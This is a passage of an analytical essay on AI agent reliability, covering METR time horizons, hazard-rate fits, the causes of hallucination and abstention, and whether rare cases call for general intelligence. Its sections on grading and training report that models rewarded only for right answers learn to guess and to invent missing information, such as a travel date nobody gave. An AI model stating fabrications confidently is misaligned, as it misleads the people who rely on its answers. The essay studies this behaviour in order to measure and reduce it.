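Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives a horizon of *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β) at any success rate *p*. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon would be *h* × (1/99)^(1/β).

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was thus partly like agent A, whose owner can learn which jobs to withhold, and partly like agent B, which may fail on any job.

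METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which dependable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result, since an agent that passes 99 tasks and fails one because of a faulty scoring program gets the same score as an agent that really fails 1% of the time.

A 99% horizon read off the fitted curve is unreliable. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%. By the formula above, those two numbers imply a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. METR then refitted the curve with all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record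 was strictly better, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to allow for failures on easy tasks. By the same formula, the 99% horizon rises to about four minutes, so a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimate more than tenfold.

### The trend up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old one. METR's update also included open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows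 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker there at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

The speed of the trend is better established than any single point on it. According to another note by METR (2026), the error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29% of the 228 tasks in the older set have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than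 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Extending the trend into the future is riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves that match the record equally well but diverge afterward. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. METR's own alternative fits change them much less, at most doubling them for recent models. But even the step from 50% to 80% depends noticeably on the choice of curve.

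### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. It uses the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients or machine parts last. For an agent, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) models this rate as constant, so an agent has a half-life like a radioactive atom, and that half-life is its 50% horizon. This is the same compounding argument, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

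If an agent's chance of failing in each minute of work stays constant, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original METR study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which is close enough to the predicted third given how noisy the data are.

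People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have left them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might simply result from pooling people of different ability.

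In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, *k*. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*h*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people.

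A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone proved little. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was clearly below 1 for every model, and he withdrew his hypothesis on 4 February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives a typical shape parameter of about 0.6, which has hardly changed as models have improved. Newer models have a lower hazard throughout the task, but it falls in the same proportion as in older models.

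A falling hazard is partly good news, because success on very long tasks drops more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. But if the two curves meet at 50%, the one with the falling hazard is lower for shorter tasks, which are the ones people would most like to leave to an agent unsupervised. The same trade-off applies to the human shape of 0.37 and the machines' 0.6. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, these curves imply that the person would be more likely to succeed at a month-long project and the agent at a five-minute chore.

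### What does a 27-hour horizon imply at 99%?

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the highest that Kinniment and colleagues found. The table gives its horizons at other success rates under five curves. For METR's own curve, a slope β of 1 matches the ratio between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two published horizons, and a slope of 0.6 roughly matches the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
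|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 2.7 hours | 46 seconds | 1 second |

The curves are set to give the same horizon at 50% success. At 80%, the longest horizon is about three times the shortest, and at 99% it is 30 times the shortest. Out of every 1,000 ten-minute tasks, an agent with a constant hazard would fail about 4, and one with a Weibull shape of 0.6 would fail about 32.

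Nobody can yet choose between these curves from the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. When METR left out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results, several curves did about equally well, including the Weibull and most versions of METR's own. The curves nearly coincide in the middle of the range, where the measurements are, but diverge at the ends. Ord reports a case in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain."

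The most extreme figures deserve little trust. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the human 99% horizon would be about a twentieth of a second. People do make slips on trivial tasks, but their work doesn't become unreliable after a twentieth of a second. The Weibull curve summarises how people did on tasks that took minutes or hours, and it is no guide to much shorter ones. The same caution applies to the two-second horizon in the table.

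### Are longer tasks riskier, or just harder?

All these hazard rates are inferred indirectly, because METR records whether each attempt passed, not when the agent went wrong. Ord and Hamilton compared short tasks with different, longer tasks, and treated the drop in success as if it showed what happens during a single task. But a task that takes a professional eight hours is usually harder as well as longer. METR excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent may fail at a long debugging job because it never understands the fault, in which case it would fail even if the job took only a few steps.

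Mixing tasks of different difficulty can also make the overall hazard fall when the hazard of each task is constant. Ord warned of this in a footnote to his original paper. If half of all tasks carry a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 5%, then 27.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of those failures are on the risky tasks, so the remaining attempts are mainly on the safer ones, and the failure rate drops to 20.5% in the second hour and 14.8% in the third. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that agents become more reliable as they work. Hamilton's shapes below 1 could come from the same effect.

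Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, provide evidence that agents' failures depend a good deal on task difficulty. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time a person needs. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 30-minute task would carry up to 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. For tasks of this length, which include most of what a refund clerk or an assistant does, human time seems to be a poor guide to whether an agent will fail.

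If the chance of success depended only on a task's length and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task should have been all passes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular task and less on luck during the attempt, which makes simple compounding a less complete explanation of failure. This is encouraging for anyone automating a narrow job, because testing the agent on that job shows how it is likely to perform there later. Still, 17% of the sets mixed passes and failures, which is a lot of unpredictability for a business that wants 99.9% reliability.

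Horizons measured on software are also a poor guide to other work. In a follow-up to the original study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, as an agent might when booking a hotel on a website. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon on programming would correspond to between 16 and 40 minutes of such work, at only 50% success, though the gap may well have narrowed since. The airline requests in τ-bench would take a human clerk minutes, yet the best agents in the Princeton study completed only about 80% of them.

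Even within technical work, benchmarks can overstate how long a task models can reliably complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their scores on other benchmarks, then compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside the companies. For the same models, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His estimates are probably too high, because they put the best 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours, which is about the 50% horizon that METR measured two months later. Real work may also include requests that nobody could complete, which would lower the companies' figures. But by Naam's numbers, OpenAI's own 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, and even the lowest 80% horizon in the table above is 13 times that.

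### How quickly could the next nines come?

Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon as for the 50% horizon, 213 days against 212, and METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If the horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time about 22 months after they first completed half of them. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, that delay would be about three years.

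Each nine after that would take another 12 months under a constant hazard and 20 months under the Weibull curve. A fixed interval is roughly what we'd expect from Karpathy's rule of equal work if developers put in the same effort each year. Neither curve implies a level of reliability that agents can't reach. On this evidence, LeCun's formula implies a delay and doesn't support the claim that today's models will never become dependable.

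Some failures may be equally likely however short the task is. One of METR's alternative fits is a curve in which the success rate never exceeds 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve matched the data about as well as the others. If agents really have such a ceiling, they can't complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time. Repeatedly doubling the time horizon would not help unless these failures also became rarer as models improved.

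## Are confident errors built into language models?

A language model can state a plausible falsehood as fact, even in answer to a one-line question. Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in autumn, when he was born.

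A business can plan for an agent that flags fare questions it can't answer, because a clerk can take over, but an invented fare rule goes straight to the customer. If the way language models work makes such errors unavoidable, that limits how dependable they can become even on the shortest tasks, like the 99.5% ceiling in one of METR's fitted curves.

### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

A language model's training text includes many sentences like "she was born on 4 May", so the model learns that a date follows "born on". When the model has never seen a person's birthday, a date is still the most likely continuation, so it produces one that sounds right. This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true.

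Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, make the point precise by comparing two jobs, writing true statements and recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and the model has to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement as true if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The researchers prove that

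error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the probability threshold, which measures one way the output departs from the training text. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero.

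The model can only guess when it sorts birthdays it has never seen, so its error rate in sorting them is near 50%. That means almost every such birthday it writes will be wrong.

Other errors occur because a model is bad at a task that follows a rule, such as counting letters, which a better model can learn. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. More intelligence, general or otherwise, helps with this kind of error. It doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, which can't be deduced from a rule. To avoid errors there, a system must either have the fact or answer that it doesn't.

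### What facts seen only once reveal

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, helps predict how often a model trained only to predict text can be expected to invent a birthday. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The estimated chance that her next bird will be of a new species is 20/100, or 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species are still missing from her list.

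If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but the number of them indicates how many other people's birthdays the text never mentions. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

With *N* training examples and 364 wrong answers per question, the full lower bound on the hallucination rate is the share of facts seen once, minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus δ. For 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the subtracted terms total about two percentage points, so the 20% becomes 18%. The bound holds with 99% probability for facts that are random and unrelated to one another, even if the training text contains some "I don't know" answers.

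A model can avoid these errors if δ is large, meaning that it no longer imitates the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. They give the example of a system that answers some questions using a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing poorly.

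*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this work builds, does not define truth separately from the source text. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but its birthday theorem still covers only facts with no pattern. Fare rules often resemble one another, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often an airline's agent will invent one.

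### How grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading, and only WildBench gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

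*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

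*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline.

A business deciding whether to skip a review faces the same calculation. In the earlier example, where a review costs one dollar and a failure costs 50, skipping the review saves a dollar on each success and loses a net 49 dollars on each failure. This corresponds to a penalty of 49 points and *t* = 0.98.

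*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a simple check on four models to see how scoring affects developers' choices. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
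|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined to answer most often. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it improves every model's score when each error is penalized one point.

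Telling a model the penalty for an error is not enough if the model can't judge how likely it is to be wrong. In the same experiment, the models declined more often when told that the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the check, though, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

There are also reasons to doubt that benchmarks are the main cause. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring, so the effect of changing the leaderboards remains a prediction. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A company whose customers share that preference has a reason to build a model that guesses, whatever the benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold,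 and that the new scoring treats harmless and dangerous errors alike.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) traces the same incentive to training. Developers often reward a model only when its final result is correct, which teaches it to give a definite answer even when a question has no good one. More reasoning can make this worse. The paper cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which models used the extra reasoning to make up information missing from the question. An agent with this habit might assume a travel date the customer never gave instead of asking for it.

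Models may still have the information they need to abstain. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often it was right, though the match worsened after further training. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is true.

### Do the impossibility proofs rule out dependable systems?

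Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) went further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concluding that no training method or design can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. It sets out a table with a row for each language model and a column for each possible question. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as anything other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. A small change to the definition makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

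The proof defines the correct answers only after the models' answers are known. It shows that every model would be wrong in some conceivable world, but not how often any model is wrong in the actual one. Its definition of hallucination also doesn't distinguish a system that makes one mistake in an infinite list of questions from one that is always wrong.

The theorem also applies to every program that answers questions after learning from examples, whatever its design. That would include a generally intelligent program, so the theorem can't show that dependable software needs general intelligence.

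Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. A model that fails on every message longer than a million characters fails on infinitely many inputs, but a refund desk will probably never receive one of them. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, provided that something is known in advance about how long inputs tend to be. The proof does not assume that language has patterns from which a model could generalise, so it may require far more data than anyone has. It therefore shows that errors need not be common, but not that they will be rare in practice.

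Xu and colleagues argue that even a model that can decline to answer will be wrong in *some* possible world if it answers any question outside its training data. That is true, but again it doesn't show whether the model will be wrong in the actual world. They accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from a database or another tool, as a booking agent does. Their advice against using unaided language models for safety-critical decisions may be sensible, but the theorem gives it little support because it sets no minimum error rate.

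Imamura works out what abstention can and can't achieve. A system that declines every question is never wrong, so the useful measure is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. No program can correctly say "yes" to every statement provable in ordinary arithmetic and "no" to every statement that arithmetic refutes, so a program that is never wrong about these statements must leave some unanswered. In principle, a program can settle every question in some other fields of mathematics, and can always determine whether a booking in a finite database meets a written refund rule.

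A later theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the model must combine several pieces of knowledge. The impossibility disappears when those pieces agree perfectly or only one fact is relevant, though the paper suggests that few useful cases are so simple. Looking up one passenger's ticket price may be such a case, but reconciling three contradictory policy pages is not.

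OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, says flatly that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It also disputes that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid them. Similarly, a new clerk who knows one airline's rules can easily say that she doesn't know another's, though she may find it harder to notice that she has misunderstood a rule she thinks she knows.

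### What is handing over worth?

The value of abstention depends on whether the agent declines the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, or 5%, and then starts handing the 200 requests it is least sure of to a clerk. If those 200 contain 40 of the 50 errors, the agent makes only 10 errors on the remaining 800, or 1.25%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 will contain about 10 errors, leaving 40 among the other 800, and the error rate is still 5% even though the clerk handles just as many requests.

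If the agent errs on a share *e* of all cases and hands over a share *h* that contains a share *c* of the errors, its error rate on the rest is *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *h*). Cutting errors from 5% to 1.25% adds about six tenths of a nine. To reach 99.9% by handing over 200 of every 1,000 requests, the agent could make at most 0.8 errors on the 800 it keeps, so the 200 would have to contain more than 98% of its errors. Few agents are likely to be that good at spotting their own mistakes. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks had confidence scores little better than chance at separating successes from failures, so they are near the case in which handing over requests leaves the error rate at 5%.

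If the clerk gets 5% of her 200 requests wrong, she adds 10 errors, bringing the desk's total to 20 errors in 1,000 requests. The agent would have handled 160 of her 200 requests correctly.

### Do current models know more or decline more?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how much models know and how often they guess. The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals.

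Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers among those fully right or wrong | 24% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon made less than a quarter as many errors because it declined to answer far more often. Gemini 4 Carbon would be the safer choice where a clerk can take the questions it declines. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

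A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

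The reason for improvement has varied by developer. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini because it declined to answer more often; its accuracy was slightly lower. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered more questions correctly than its rivals but was less likely to decline when it lacked the answer. Anthropic's models also became more accurate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score on a set of hard factual questions as 60.1% correct, up from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on only 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. In these comparisons, the largest reductions in error came from declining to answer, and more accurate models were not reliably more cautious.

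Even Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong in 7% of the answers it chose to give in full, so it had barely passed 90% reliability, the first "nine". But these are expert questions that test memory, and a refund agent can read the airline's policy before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that searching for documents reduces hallucinations, but add that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing, and that no search will correct a miscalculated refund.

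## Do rare and unfamiliar cases call for general intelligence?

An agent that can read the fare rules doesn't have to remember them, but some requests fall outside every rule. A customer asks for a refund on a ticket that her late father bought with a voucher from an airline that has since merged with this one. The refund desk may never get that request again, but next week it will get another just as odd. Such cases form a long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. An argument that dependable software needs general intelligence starts from them:

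1. Everyday requests have a long tail, so some of them will always be of kinds that the system has not met.
2. Training and patching make a system reliable only on kinds of request that it has met, or on close relatives of them.
3. To deal with the others, a system has to carry over what it understands about familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.
4. A system that can do this for everyday requests has general intelligence.
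5. The last nines of reliability therefore need general intelligence.

On this argument, ordinary work would stop reducing errors once the remaining failures are rare. Fixing a common failure helps many customers, but fixing a rare one helps almost nobody, and the next failure is of another kind. If that is right, Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work doesn't hold for rare failures.

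### Who holds this view

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, comes closest to making the full argument that rare cases call for general intelligence. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that unless people carefully limit how an AI system is used, there will always be a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix, and that "all those fixes are AI-complete themselves," meaning as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. Such limits are easier to set for a refund desk than for a household robot.

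Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases further away. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he concluded that deep learning suits jobs where the stakes are low and rough results are good enough. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. An agent that looks up a booking in a database and works out the refund with a calculator already does this to a small extent, so Marcus's diagnosis leaves more room for engineering solutions than Brooks's does.

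In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished intelligence from skill, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He published a set of puzzles, ARC, to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more computing. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but he did not consider it generally intelligent.

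Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He described a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compared models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but will probably have a less impressive career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score well on tests but disappoint in use.

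Of the four, only Brooks says outright that fixing the special cases takes general intelligence. The others mainly support the claim that models transfer their knowledge poorly. All these statements predate the models of late 2026.

### How much of everyday use is new?

Suppose an airline has sorted 100,000 logged requests into kinds, and 400 of them are each the only one of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next request has about a 0.4% chance of being of a new kind. At 1,000 requests a day, about four would be of a new kind. An agent that failed on all of these could handle at most 99.6% of requests correctly. Even if it never failed on a familiar request, it would have to handle at least three out of four new kinds correctly to reach 99.9%, and 39 out of 40 to reach 99.99%.

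Patching each new kind of request after the agent fails on it is a slow way to reach high reliability. Suppose the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of requests, roughly as the number of different words grows in a long text, and the agent fails on each new kind once and gets it right after that. The refund desk would then need more than four years of requests to reach 99.9%, and more than 400 years to reach 99.99%. A company that ran refund desks for many airlines would collect cases faster, but it would still need a hundred times as many to cut its failure rate tenfold. If patching were the only way to cover rare cases, the pessimists would be right about the highest levels of reliability.

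But the 0.4% figure depends on how someone sorted the log. Every request is new if you sort by passenger and date, and none is if you sort only into "refunds" and "changes". It is more useful to treat two requests as the same kind when the same procedure settles both, though that depends on who or what is following the procedure. The voucher from the merged airline is a new kind of case for a program that looks up voucher codes in a list, but an ordinary voucher for a clerk who knows that the new company took over the old one's debts. The number of unfamiliar cases therefore depends partly on the system, and a system that carries over more of what it knows from one case to another will meet fewer of them.

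### Do models fail on whatever they have not seen?

Language models can help solve problems whose solutions were not in their training text. In 2023, FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with an automated evaluator, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. An airline's log is also a poor guide to what was in a model's training data. A request that is unique at one airline may resemble thousands in the complaint forums, court rulings and policy manuals that the model trained on, and larger models retain more of this rare material.

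Success with unfamiliar mathematics is compatible with Sutskever's complaint, because a proof needs only one success in many attempts. So we can still make the weaker claim that models are less reliable on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. How much this matters depends on the reliability target. If the agent got 80% of its new requests right and made no other mistakes, it would fail on 0.08% of all requests, which meets a target of 99.9% but not 99.99%.

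Many odd requests are new only as combinations. The customer with the voucher needs the rule on vouchers, the rule on deceased passengers and the terms of the merger, each of which may be familiar by itself. Albayaydh and colleagues review evidence that models find such combinations much harder than their parts. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which an agent plans a trip of several days under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it met most single constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that added separate programs to check the plans reached about 65%. These models are old, but the improvement is still informative because much of it came from ordinary software around the model. The review also cites findings that making models larger does not by itself close the gap between handling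 single parts and handling combinations.

*AI's Reliability Gap* objects that handling rare cases with ever larger models is expensive. It argues that on standard benchmarks, developers have had to multiply their computing power for each roughly equal gain in accuracy. Effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, but shortages of money and electricity may slow that growth. The essay also says that nobody can be confident about how reliability will respond to more computing power. If the objection is right, the final gains in reliability could be too expensive for some uses, but that would not show that those uses need general intelligence.

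### How general does the ability have to be?

Chollet's own classification weakens the argument that a system needs general intelligence to carry knowledge over to new cases. He distinguishes *broad* generalisation, in which a system handles unforeseen situations within one wide field such as driving or housework, from *extreme* generalisation, in which it handles entirely new tasks across many fields, as people do. A refund agent needs broad generalisation at most, because it has to handle unfamiliar vouchers but doesn't have to learn unrelated tasks such as repairing a boiler. Refunds can involve any other part of life, since a customer's story may include a funeral, a flood or a court order. But the agent only has to know what a court order means for a refund, which requires much less knowledge than arguing a case.

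How people perform on unfamiliar websites also gives little reason to think that general intelligence would be enough for dependability. WebArena tests agents on everyday tasks in copies of working websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the share of tasks agents completed rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, while people complete about 78%, still well short of 90%. Businesses get better results partly because a clerk can take a strange case to a supervisor.

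### Can a product refuse unusual requests?

A company can reduce the number of rare requests its agent handles by limiting what the agent accepts, which is the boxing in that Brooks allows for. It might accept only single-passenger tickets bought directly from the airline, with refunds below 500 dollars. Ordinary code can enforce those limits because a database records the ticket type and the amount. If the limits sent 100 of the day's 1,000 requests to a clerk, including three of the four new ones, one new request would remain among the other 900, or about 0.1%.

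Evidence on agents gives some support to the case for narrow products. Albayaydh and colleagues found the most credible progress in choosing a tool for a single request, short web tasks and tightly defined programming jobs. They also report that agents generally fail more often as their set of tools grows larger and more varied.

A narrow subject can still be difficult. The banking version of τ-bench gives an agent 698 help documents from a fictional financial company, covering 21 kinds of product. In the results that *AI's Reliability Gap* collects, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in about 37% of attempts and solved about 21% of the tasks four times out of four. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% of them all four times. GPT-5.5 was evidently dependable on some tasks and rarely succeeded on others, so a bank that could identify the dependable ones could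 automate those, perhaps a fifth of its help desk's work.

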